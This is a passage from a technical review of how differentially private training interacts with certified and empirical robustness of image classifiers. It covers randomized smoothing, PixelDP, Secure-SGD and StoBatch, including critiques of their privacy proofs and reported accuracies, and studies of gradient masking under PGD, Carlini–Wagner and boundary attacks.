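PixelDP's bound is much looser. With the same noise and the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it certifies a radius of only about 0.20, compared with 0.64. The bound is looser because it describes Gaussian noise by a single pair of numbers, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\delta_r$, not because it uses differential privacy. Gaussian differential privacy, a newer form of the theory, describes the noise by how many standard deviations a change can shift a bell curve, much like $\mu$ in the quick estimate of a training budget. A change of size $r$ shifts the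 noisy image by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations, which leads to the same formula that gave the radius of 0.64. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to certify a classifier that removes noise from the image in many steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones.

### Why the vote needs thousands of copies

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure of Cohen and colleagues estimates it by sampling:

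1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a value that lies below the true $p_A$ with a probability of at least 99.9%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion.
4. Use one minus this bound as the upper limit for $p_B$. The radius is then $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}$ of the bound. If the bound is not above one half, abstain.

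The copies in step 2 must be new because the candidate may have won the first vote partly by luck, so its share of that vote would tend to overstate $p_A$.

A small sample gives a low bound, and therefore a short radius, even for a prediction that is very stable. For $\sigma = 0.5$ the radii work out as follows:

| Noisy copies | Radius if 90% of copies agree | Radius if all copies agree |
|---|---|---|
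| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

The middle column approaches its limit of 0.64 fairly quickly. The right-hand column keeps growing slowly, because a unanimous vote among 100 copies is quite likely even if the true $p_A$ is only 99%. The number of copies therefore limits the radius, to 3.8 times $\sigma$ for 100,000 copies. Curves of certified accuracy for a given $\sigma$ drop abruptly to zero at this radius.

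Certification is therefore slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one such card. Predicting a class without a radius is much faster, since 100 noisy copies of the image are usually enough to identify the most common class.

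The guarantee covers only the ideal vote over all possible noise, while a deployed classifier votes over a finite sample of noise. An attacker who makes a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the classifier will then often abstain. It will very rarely return a wrong class, but a hospital that needs an answer should count frequent abstentions as a successful attack.

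### The training budget is missing from the formula

The radius depends only on $\sigma$, $p_A$ and $p_B$. The formula holds for any base classifier, including one trained with DP-SGD, and does not contain the privacy budget epsilon. If a network trained with a budget of 1 and a network trained without privacy both assign 90% of an image's noisy copies to the same class at the same $\sigma$, they receive the same certified radius for that image.

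Certification uses none of the privacy budget, because of the post-processing property of differential privacy. A hospital could certify a million new scans without changing the epsilon for its training patients. The privacy guarantee does not cover the new scans, which were not in the training set.

Some methods fall outside this rule. RRISE avoids most of the sampling by training an additional network to predict the vote. If a hospital trained that network on its private scans, it would use the patients' data a second time and would have to count the added privacy loss toward the budget. The same applies to choosing $\sigma$ based on results for the training images. Many of the strongest certified classifiers first pass each noisy image through a denoiser, a network that removes the noise. If the denoiser were trained on the private scans without DP-SGD, neither it nor the complete classifier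 would have a privacy guarantee.

The training budget affects the certificate only through how well the private network classifies noisy images. The network's clean accuracy doesn't determine its certified accuracy, because noise with a large $\sigma$ moves an image far from anything that a network sees in ordinary training. Cohen and colleagues added noise with the same $\sigma$ to the training images, and found that certified accuracy fell if the training and certification noise levels differed, especially if the training noise was smaller. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certified accuracy was close to zero when they left the noise out of training.

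### A small loss of confidence

If DP-SGD makes a network's answers slightly less consistent on noisy copies of an input, a large certified radius shrinks by much more than a small one, because $\Phi^{-1}$ is nearly a straight line around 0.5 and very steep close to 1. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a fall in $p_A$ from 0.60 to 0.58 shortens the radius by about 0.03, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 shortens it by 0.22.

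The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues for $\sigma = 0.5$ show how many images such a fall could affect. The second column below gives the smallest $p_A$ that certifies each size, and the third gives their certified accuracy. The last column gives the certified accuracy we calculate would remain if every image's $p_A$ were 1.7 percentage points lower, using linear interpolation between the published sizes.

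| Size of change (L2) | Smallest $p_A$ needed | Certified accuracy | With $p_A$ 1.7 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 66% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 69.1% | 55% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 43% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 93.3% | 32% | 29% |
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 22% | 14% |
| 1.25 | 99.4% | 14% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 99.87% | 8% | 0% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, but certified accuracy falls by more than a third at size 1.0 and to zero at larger sizes. These figures assume an equal loss for every image. The easiest images would probably lose less than the others, so the zeros in the last two rows are too pessimistic. A more realistic assumption would still give the same pattern. A private model may match a non-private one on clean images and at small sizes, and still be much worse at large ones.

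A developer could try to compensate with a larger $\sigma$, since the radius is proportional to it, but more noise makes the images harder to classify and so lowers $p_A$. For the networks of Cohen and colleagues, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1.0 increased certified accuracy at size 1.5 from 8% to 14% but reduced clean accuracy from 66% to 47%. Higher resolution eases this trade-off because averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of the noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the noise, and hence twice the radius, at the same accuracy. A medical scan with many more pixels than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 might therefore tolerate a larger $\sigma$.

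### What models without privacy achieve

Certified accuracy has risen considerably since 2019, largely thanks to better networks in front of the vote. A method by Carlini and colleagues removes the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise, and passes the result to a strong pretrained classifier. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this method on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies per image. They compared it with their own, in which an additional smoothed network picks the noise level for each image:

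| CIFAR-10, no privacy | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Certified at 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 87% | 57% | 35% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 73% | 49% | 38% | 20% |
| Diffusion denoiser, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 48% | 32% | 25% | 14% |
| Noise level chosen per image, fine-tuned classifier | 71% | 45% | 34% | 18% |

No single noise level is best at every size. The zero in the last column at $\sigma = 0.25$ is due to the sampling ceiling again, since 10,000 copies can certify at most 3.2 times $\sigma$, or 0.8. Choosing the noise for each image gives one classifier that does reasonably well at every size, but in this table a fixed $\sigma$ chosen for a given size always does better at that size.

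The diffusion-denoiser rows use off-the-shelf networks, so they understate what the method can achieve. Sun and colleagues note that fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images improves results significantly. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) observed in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so its output differs from the images the classifier was trained on. They searched for the most harmful noise, trained the classifier on the resulting images, and reported the highest certified accuracies to date for smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

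At smaller perturbation sizes, smoothing competes with networks whose design limits how fast their scores can change. Certificates for these networks need no sampling and have no chance of error. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a clean accuracy of 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracies of 70.6%, 57.2% and 42.5% at L2 sizes of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports higher clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than earlier networks of this kind. However, the diffusion-denoiser model has a certified accuracy of 57% at size 0.5, well above the 2025 network's 42.5% at the smaller size of 0.42.

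These models also benefit from data that a private developer may not have. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with limited rates of change, reports that certified accuracy keeps rising as developers add synthetic training images. It cites one group that found each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about five points. A hospital could use such images without spending more of its privacy budget only if the generator had never seen its patients' scans or had been trained privately.

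De and colleagues' 40-layer network, trained with a privacy budget of 1, classifies just under 57% of images correctly. Even if it could certify all of those images, it would fall just short of the 57% certified at size 0.5 in the best row of the table.

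## The first measurements: Secure-SGD and StoBatch

In 2019, Phan and colleagues presented Secure-SGD, which trains a network with DP-SGD and also certifies its predictions. They concluded from their experiments that protecting the training data trades off against provable robustness. Their next system, StoBatch, adds noise to the training images and the training objective instead of the gradients, and the same noise enlarges the certified radius. Both papers report that the privacy budget has large effects, but few of their results are certified accuracies in the usual sense.

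### How Secure-SGD combines the two guarantees

Secure-SGD adds Gaussian noise in two places, each with its own budget. Noise on the clipped gradients protects the training data, as in any DP-SGD run, and determines $\varepsilon$. Noise on the output of the first hidden layer provides a PixelDP certificate with robustness budget $\varepsilon_r$. In the original algorithm, the gradient noise is uniform, and only the hidden-layer noise varies from neuron to neuron. Wu and colleagues, who call Secure-SGD the first framework for both guarantees, instead describe the uneven noise as part of the gradient step.

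At prediction time, the network classifies an image many times with fresh hidden-layer noise and averages the scores. It then searches for the largest change to the image that still passes PixelDP's test.

During training, the printed algorithm draws the hidden-layer noise once, before the first step, and adds the same values to every image in every batch. This constant offset acts like a bias term, so the network would not learn to handle noise that varies. Lecuyer and colleagues had found that networks trained without noise have certified accuracy close to zero. The software may redraw the noise at each step, which would remove the problem.

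### The heterogeneous Gaussian mechanism

PixelDP sets the noise with a classical formula that holds only for $\varepsilon_r \le 1$ and treats all neurons alike. Phan and colleagues removed both restrictions. Their heterogeneous Gaussian mechanism gives each of the $K$ neurons a share $r_k$ of the noise, with shares that add up to 1. Neuron $k$ receives Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2 K r_k$, so equal shares of $1/K$ bring back uniform noise. Their Theorem 3 states that the layer is $(\varepsilon_r, \delta_r)$-private for any positive $\varepsilon_r$ if

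$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon_r}\left(\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{s + \varepsilon_r}\right), \qquad s = \ln\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{1}{\delta_r}\right).$$

$\Delta$ is the sensitivity of the layer, which measures how far an allowed change to the image can move its output. If the change moves neuron $k$ by $v_k$, then $\Delta$ is the largest possible value of

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{K r_k}}.$$

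Dividing each neuron's output by $\sqrt{K r_k}$ gives the noise the same variance at every neuron, so the theorem follows from the usual argument for Gaussian noise. The privacy loss, taken here over changes to the image, is Gaussian, and $\sigma$ must be large enough to keep it within $\varepsilon_r$ with probability at least $1 - \delta_r$.

Uneven noise helps if the neurons that an attacker can move furthest also get the most noise. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the worst allowed change moves them by 1 and 0.25. With equal shares of the noise, the sensitivity is 1.03. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.88, so the same guarantee needs a $\sigma$ about 14% smaller. Swapping those two shares raises the sensitivity to 1.59.

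The theorem's bound is valid but not tight. The table compares it with the classical formula and with the exact requirement for uniform Gaussian noise, which follows from the Balle and Wang formula used earlier for gradient noise. The sensitivity is 1 and $\delta_r$ is 0.00001.

| $\varepsilon_r$ | Classical formula | Theorem 3, equal shares | Exact requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.84 | 4.85 | 3.73 |
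| 4 | does not apply | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 8 | does not apply | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the exact method needs less noise, but they favor the new mechanism because it can distribute the noise unevenly.

Anyone who recomputes their certificates should start from the theorem, because the printed formula for the certified radius divides by $\varepsilon_r$ twice and the theorem divides by it once. This is presumably a misprint, since nothing in the proof supports it, but code that used the printed formula would report a radius eight times too long at $\varepsilon_r = 8$. Their sensitivity bound for L-infinity attacks also divides each neuron's weights by $K r_k$ instead of $\sqrt{K r_k}$, which understates the sensitivity of neurons that have more than an equal share of the noise.

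Large values of $\varepsilon_r$ also help less than they seem to. To pass PixelDP's test with $\varepsilon_r = 8$, the top class's score would have to be about $e^{16}$, or nine million, times the runner-up's. The value of 8 in the CIFAR-10 experiments can therefore only set the amount of noise in the network, and the search at prediction time has to find a much smaller value for each image.

### What the headline figures measure

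Phan and colleagues used small convolutional networks, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. In both networks, a fully connected layer of 256 units followed the convolutional layers. The batch size was 128. They attacked the networks with four methods, all of which limit the L-infinity size of the change and assume the attacker knows the network's weights. The simplest, FGSM, changes every pixel by the full allowed amount in whichever direction increases the loss. The other three take several smaller steps, ten on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10.

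The evidence for the trade-off consists of two sweeps over the privacy budget. On MNIST, Secure-SGD's "conventional accuracy" rose by 29.67% on average as epsilon increased from 0.2 to 2. On CIFAR-10, it rose by 18.17% as epsilon increased from 2 to 10. Both increases appear to be in percentage points, since the StoBatch paper describes a fall from 78.64% to 41.64% as a 37% drop.

Phan and colleagues define conventional accuracy as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, but they introduce the plots behind these two figures as showing certified accuracy under attack. Several details indicate that the plots show neither certified accuracy nor clean accuracy:

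- The MNIST plot's caption gives the metric as conventional accuracy and specifies an L-infinity attack of size 0.1. An attack size would be irrelevant if the images were unaltered.
- The comparison includes plain DP-SGD and AdLM, an earlier private training method from the same group. Neither method offers a certificate.
- The StoBatch paper uses the same two metrics and the same four attacks, and states explicitly that it measured conventional accuracy under L-infinity attacks.

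The figures are therefore almost certainly accuracy under attack. Phan and colleagues quantify gains in certified accuracy only for networks trained without privacy, where their mechanism improved on PixelDP by 8.63 points on average on CIFAR-10 and by 4.17 points on MNIST for attack sizes up to 0.3.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on certified accuracy, so if it is low at a small privacy budget, certified accuracy must be low too. But certified accuracy could be far below this bound at every budget, and it need not rise by 30 points when accuracy under attack does.

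Phan and colleagues report no clean accuracy alongside the sweeps, so the results also cannot distinguish a less accurate network from a more sensitive one. On CIFAR-10, the whole gain could come from better classification of unaltered images. De and colleagues' 16-layer network gained almost 15 points of clean accuracy between budgets of 2 and 8. On MNIST, Abadi and colleagues' network gained only five points between budgets of 0.5 and 2, so a gain of 30 points would require either a steep loss of clean accuracy below 0.5 or an increase in sensitivity.

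Adding noise to the hidden layer made Secure-SGD a modest 3.8 points more accurate under attack than plain DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, and 10.74 points more accurate on MNIST. The attack used only three steps, however, and a stronger one might have widened or narrowed the CIFAR-10 gap.

### Whether the noise shares are free of privacy cost

Secure-SGD gives more noise to the neurons that affect the loss most. For each neuron it computes the average size of the loss derivative over the training set $D$ of $n$ examples,

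$$s_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in D}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial h_k(x)}\right|^{\beta}, \qquad r_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j},$$

where $h_k$ is the output of neuron $k$ and the exponent $\beta$ was 1 in the experiments. Phan and colleagues describe this as a preprocessing step with a pretrained model. They argue that it cannot leak private information because the shares serve only the robustness certificate and have no effect on the private training.

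The argument fails on both counts. The shares do affect training, because they determine the noise in the hidden layer, which affects every gradient. DP-SGD's proof compares two neighbouring training sets that go through the same procedure, but here the procedure differs because each training set produces its own shares.

The shares are also an exact statistic of private data, and anyone who runs the model needs them to draw the noise. An observer who knew the pretrained model and every training example but one could test which candidates for the missing example fit the published shares. If neighbouring sets $D$ and $D'$ produce different shares, the outcome "the shares are those of $D$" has probability 1 under $D$ and 0 under $D'$. The inequality $p \le \delta + e^{\varepsilon}p'$ then holds only if $\delta$ is 1, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. The pretrained model is a further leak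 if the developer trained it on the same private data without DP-SGD.

Privacy accounting often ignores preprocessing that depends on the data, as Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024) observe in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*. They bound the additional privacy loss from steps such as filling in missing values, scaling and principal component analysis. Their bounds require the preprocessing to have limited sensitivity, which an average over tens of thousands of images could satisfy. Such a bound might cover the shares' effect on training, but not the publication of the exact shares.

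A repair would use little of the privacy budget. The developer could clip each example's list of derivatives to length 1, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the sum, and compute the shares from the result. For 60,000 images, the error in each average would be about 0.0003. This extra measurement shifts a bell curve by 0.05 standard deviations. Combined with the shift of 0.24 from the worked MNIST example, the total is $\sqrt{0.24^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.245$, so epsilon stays close to 0.9. Computing the shares from public images instead would use none of the budget.

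Without a repair, the stated epsilon applies only to Secure-SGD with uniform noise. The version with uneven noise did better by only 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on MNIST.

### StoBatch perturbs the data once

Every step of DP-SGD reads the private data and uses more of the privacy budget. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* introduced StoBatch, which adds its noise before training begins. The paper argues that later steps then use no further budget.

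StoBatch adapts the functional mechanism, an earlier technique for private regression. If a loss function is written as a polynomial in the model's weights, the private data appear only in the coefficients, so one can add noise to the coefficients and minimize the noisy polynomial. A neural network's loss is not a polynomial, so StoBatch uses Taylor approximations of it. The noise follows the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian and gives privacy guarantees without a $\delta$.

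The network has two parts. An autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input, turns each image into features, and a larger network classifies them. The total privacy budget has four terms,

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_1 + \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\gamma_x} + \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\gamma} + \varepsilon_2.$$

The terms are, in order, the privacy budgets for the autoencoder's objective, the perturbed images, the perturbed output of the first layer, and the labels in the classification objective. The factors $\gamma_x$ and $\gamma$ depend on the batch size and on how much noise the images and the first layer receive.

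StoBatch also trains on adversarial examples. Making these from the original images would expose the private data again, so StoBatch makes them from the perturbed images. By the post-processing property, this uses no additional privacy budget if the perturbed images are private. Because the batches are fixed and don't overlap, several processors can work on different batches at the same time. With 200 attack steps per adversarial example, 600 passes through CIFAR-10 took about three days, compared with more than 30 days when processing one batch at a time.

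### A gap in StoBatch's privacy proof

The guarantee depends on the perturbed images being private, but the published algorithm does not ensure this. It draws one set of Laplace noise values, divides them by the batch size $B$, and adds the same result to every image. The proof relies on the noise being identical across images, because it sums the batch's $B$ noise terms and treats the total as a single Laplace draw.

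The shared noise makes the sum of the batch private, but not the individual images. Someone who knows one patient's scan and sees its perturbed version can subtract one from the other to find the noise, then remove it from every other scan in the batch. Differential privacy has to hold even against an observer who knows all records but one. Training reads the perturbed images individually, so the proof cannot rely on the privacy of their sum. A released model contains only the final weights, which may reveal much less, but the proof does not bound how much.

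Drawing separate noise for each image at the same scale would still not give the claimed privacy guarantee. The proof sets the sensitivity of the images to 1, which covers only changes whose absolute pixel differences add up to at most 1. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, so the differences between two images can add up to 1,568. With the paper's MNIST settings, the claimed privacy loss from the perturbed images is about half of $\varepsilon_1$, but the worst case for replacing one image would be about 790 times $\varepsilon_1$.

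The size of the noise suggests that the network learns to subtract the fixed noise. At a total budget of 0.2 on MNIST, the noise on each pixel has a scale of at least 30, about 15 times the full range of pixel values. Fresh noise of that size would hide the digits. The paper notes that the network converges to weights fitted to the particular noise drawn for training, and that fresh draws at prediction time notably reduce accuracy at small budgets. The privacy budgets below are therefore given as stated.

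### How the privacy noise enters the certificate

Unlike the radius formula for a network trained with DP-SGD, StoBatch's formula contains the privacy budget, because the noise on the images and the first layer serves both purposes. The certified radius is the largest value of

$$R = \frac{\Delta_R\,\varepsilon_r}{B\,\varepsilon_1\left(\Delta_x + \Delta_h/2\right)}$$

for which the lower bound on the top class's average score exceeds $e^{2\varepsilon_r}$ times the upper bound on the runner-up's. The ratio $\Delta_R/(B\varepsilon_1)$ is the scale of the noise on each pixel. $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_h$ state how much a change of unit size can alter the image and the first layer.

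With $\varepsilon_r$ held fixed, halving $\varepsilon_1$ doubles the noise and therefore the radius. But $\varepsilon_r$ does not stay fixed, since more noise brings the two scores closer together and so lowers the largest $\varepsilon_r$ that passes the test. That value is half the logarithm of the ratio between the scores. Take an image with scores of 0.90 and 0.05, ignoring sampling error, and suppose that $\varepsilon_1$ is halved. The new radius depends on how far the scores move:

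| Scores after halving $\varepsilon_1$ | Largest $\varepsilon_r$ | Radius relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.05 (unchanged) | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| 0.85 and 0.08 | 1.18 | 1.64 |
| 0.76 and 0.18 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The certified radius grows only if the new ratio of scores is larger than the square root of the old one. In this example the old ratio was 18, so the new one must be above 4.2. A developer therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether a smaller privacy budget increases the radius.

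Sampling limits $\varepsilon_r$ as well. StoBatch estimates the average scores from 2,000 runs on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and bounds the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the runner-up's score after 2,000 runs is at least 0.027, even if every run scored that class zero. This caps $\varepsilon_r$ at about 1.8, or 1.6 with 1,000 runs.

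A more serious problem is that the formula for the certified radius does not correct for the fixed training noise. At prediction time, StoBatch adds the noise values from training plus fresh noise whose scale is smaller by a factor $\psi$, which is 2 on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The paper states that this does not affect the certificate, but a PixelDP certificate depends on noise that is random when the network classifies the image. Only the fresh noise is random at that point, so the correct radius is shorter by the factor $\psi$. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the CIFAR-10 radii are ten times too long.

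### StoBatch's results

All attack sizes in the StoBatch experiments are L-infinity sizes on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, so they should be halved for comparison with the usual scale from 0 to 1. Under attacks of size 0.2 on MNIST, average accuracy was as follows:

| MNIST, accuracy under attack | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| StoBatch | 82.7% | 89.6% |
| Secure-SGD | 41.6% | 78.6% |
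| Secure-SGD with uniform noise | 11.2% | 44.1% |

Plain DP-SGD's accuracy was 77 percentage points below StoBatch's on average over the budgets tested, which puts it near the 10% that guessing would achieve. It hardly changed with the budget.

Secure-SGD lost 37 points as the privacy budget fell from 2 to 0.2, in line with the 2019 result, while StoBatch lost only seven. The gap in the privacy proof makes it hard to believe that StoBatch is strongly robust at a budget of 0.2. If the noise is a constant that the network can learn to subtract, increasing it would lower accuracy only slightly and provide little privacy.

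At a budget of 1.0, the paper reports certified accuracy on MNIST for a range of attack sizes. PixelDP is included for comparison:

| MNIST, reported certified accuracy | Size 0.05 | Size 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| StoBatch | 84.3% | 72.4% |
| Secure-SGD | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| Secure-SGD with uniform noise | 87.2% | 5.3% |
| PixelDP, no privacy | 94.2% | 9.1% |

At the small size, the three private systems are within three points of one another and seven to ten points behind PixelDP. This comparison is the closest either paper comes to measuring how much privacy reduces certified accuracy, although the systems also differ in other ways. At the large size, StoBatch is far ahead.

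These figures are not certified accuracies as defined earlier, because they depend on the attack, whereas a certificate covers every attack up to its size. At size 0.6, PixelDP's figure is 9.1% on average under three multi-step attacks and 77.5% under FGSM. The metric evidently counts attacked images that the network still classifies correctly and whose radius, measured from the attacked image, is at least the attack size. Such a radius reaches the original image, but it doesn't cover all the other changes of that size that an attacker could have made. StoBatch's own radii may also be too long by the factor $\psi$.

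On CIFAR-10, StoBatch's accuracy under attack rose from 42.0% at a budget of 2 to 46.8% at a budget of 10. Averaged over the sweep, it was 10.4 points higher than Secure-SGD's and 14.6 points higher than plain DP-SGD's. The paper also tested much longer attacks, of 100 to 2,000 steps, at a budget of 2. Averaged over attack sizes from 0.05 to 0.5, StoBatch reached 45.3% accuracy under attack and 42.6% on the certified metric, compared with 29.1% and 19.6% for Secure-SGD.

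The same increase in privacy budget from 2 to 10 had raised Secure-SGD's accuracy by 18 points in 2019, compared with fewer than five for StoBatch. The measured trade-off therefore depends heavily on the training method. StoBatch's curve could be flat because strong privacy reduces robustness only slightly, or because the network has learned to subtract its noise.

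## How clipping and gradient noise change a model's sensitivity to small input changes

Private training lowers accuracy, so a private network will usually do worse under attack even if it is no more fragile than an ordinary one. One can measure fragility separately by taking only the images a network classifies correctly without an attack and finding the share it still classifies correctly under attack. This calculation requires the network's accuracy on unaltered images, which Phan and colleagues did not report. Later attack studies did report it, and they disagree about whether private networks are more fragile.

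### Fragility on MNIST

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with ordinary SGD and with DP-SGD. The DP-SGD version used a noise multiplier $\rho$ of 1.3 and a clipping norm $C$ of 1, for a privacy budget below 5. Clean accuracy was 99.1% with ordinary SGD and 96.5% with DP-SGD.

One attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that increases the loss and, after each step, pulls the image back to within a set distance of the original. After 40 steps with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, accuracy was 80.4% for the ordinary network and 60.9% for the private one. Of the images each network had classified correctly before the attack, the ordinary network still classified 81% correctly and the private one 63%, so the private network was more fragile.

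Their other measurements also suggest that the private network was more sensitive to small input changes. The estimated L2 distance from an image to the nearest other class averaged 1.65 for the private network and 1.97 for the ordinary one. The private network's loss also curved more sharply around the test images, with a largest curvature about 100 times that of the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 81.3% for the ordinary network and 70.1% for the private one. They considered this gap too wide for a useful comparison under attack, so they measured distances instead, which were 11% shorter for the private network.

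Accuracy fell faster with attack size when $\rho$ was larger, and when $C$ was larger at the same $\rho$. To isolate clipping, they lowered $C$ while keeping the absolute size of the noise constant, and the networks became less robust. But a smaller $C$ with the same noise means a larger noise multiplier, so this experiment doesn't separate clipping from noise.

In contrast to the other results, accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack stopped falling as the attack grew stronger when the clipping norm $C$ was 3 or more. Accuracy levelled off at a higher value for larger $C$. Tursynbek and colleagues took this as a sign that privacy and robustness need not conflict.

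### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

PGD changes the image by following the gradient of the loss. If that gradient is zero or numerically useless, the attack stalls, even though adversarial examples may exist nearby. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a network look more robust than it is.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, looked for it in private MNIST models. They trained two architectures, a version of the standard LeNet and a custom convolutional network, with a learning rate of 0.05, batches of 250 and 50 passes through the data. Each attack started from 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly, so the success rates already leave out clean errors. Besides 40-step PGD, they used two attacks that measure changes in L2:

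- The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to search for the smallest change that flips the prediction. They ran it for 10,000 steps.
- The boundary attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, using only the predicted class. It needs no gradients, so masking cannot stop it. They ran it for 25,000 steps.

The table shows how often the boundary attack succeeded with changes of size 1, and how large a change the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to fool the network on every image. The privacy budgets are estimates from the Gaussian approximation used earlier, with $\delta = 0.00001$.

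| $\rho$ | $C$ | Estimated $\varepsilon$ | Boundary attack success, LeNet | Boundary attack success, custom | Carlini–Wagner size, LeNet | Carlini–Wagner size, custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary SGD | | none | 27.5% | 19.1% | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 38.0% | 19.5% | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.6 | 38.5% | 21.6% | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 1.3 | 3 | 1.6 | 41.3% | 26.6% | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 1.6 | 49.7% | 51.3% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
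| 1.3 | 10 | 1.6 | 57.2% | 86.9% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 10 | none | 41.2% | 17.0% | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 65.2% | 98.3% | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.6 | 91.5% | 93.6% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With $C = 1$, adding noise barely changes the boundary attack's success rate. Even without noise, the LeNet is more fragile than an ordinarily trained LeNet. This might be an effect of clipping or variation between training runs, since a clipping norm of 10 should distort few gradients yet gives about the same success rate. With $C = 10$, noise greatly increases the success rate, which rises on the custom network from 17.0% without noise to 86.9% at $\rho = 1.3$.

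The four rows with $\rho = 1.3$ have the same privacy budget, because $C$ doesn't affect it, so the budget does not determine how sensitive a network is to changes in its input. The learning rate probably explains why the networks' sensitivity differs. The noise added to each weight in one step has a standard deviation of $\eta\rho C/B$, and Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate $\eta$ at 0.05 as they raised $C$. If nothing counteracted it, the noise over 12,000 steps would move each weight by about 0.03 at $C = 1$ and 0.28 at $C = 10$. TensorFlow's default starting weights between the LeNet's layers of 120 and 84 units have a standard deviation of 0.10, so at $C = 10$ the accumulated noise could easily be larger than the starting weights.

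The custom networks with $C = 10$ and a noise multiplier of 2 or 3 reproduced the plateau that Tursynbek and colleagues had found. PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never succeeded on every image. But the boundary attack succeeded on 98.3% and 93.6% of the images, the highest rates in the table for this architecture. At the first fully connected layer, gradients in the private custom networks ranged from about −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 in the non-private ones, and a larger share of them was exactly zero.

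Boenisch and colleagues then deliberately produced gradient masking by training three custom networks with $\rho = 2$, clipping norms of 5, 6 and 7, and 50, 40 and 20 passes through the data. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed changes of 1.34, 1.64 and 1.82 to fool these networks on every image, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network, which made them look more robust. But the boundary attack, with changes of size 1, fooled them on 95.3%, 80.7% and 82.7% of images, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network. Testing with a single strong gradient-based attack can therefore overstate the robustness of a network with masked gradients, even if the attack runs for 20,000 steps.

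Several checks can expose the problem. An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't, taking more steps should raise any success rate below 100%, and an attack with no limit on the size of the input change should always succeed. Another check is to create adversarial examples on one network and test them on another. PGD examples made on the ordinary custom network fooled the private network trained with $\rho = 1.3$ and $C = 10$ on 70% of images, while examples made on that private network fooled the ordinary one on 10%. The paper concludes that examples transfer better from ordinary to private models than the reverse. At $C = 1$, however, the PGD figures are 58% from ordinary to private and 79% from private to ordinary.

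Cresswell cites this paper's rise in attack success from 19% to 95%, but calls the attacks membership inference, which tries to determine whether an example was in the training set. The figures are boundary attack success rates, and the 95% comes from one of the three networks built to show masking. Private networks with ordinary settings, such as those with $C = 1$ in the table, are much less fragile.

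### Private models that beat ordinary ones

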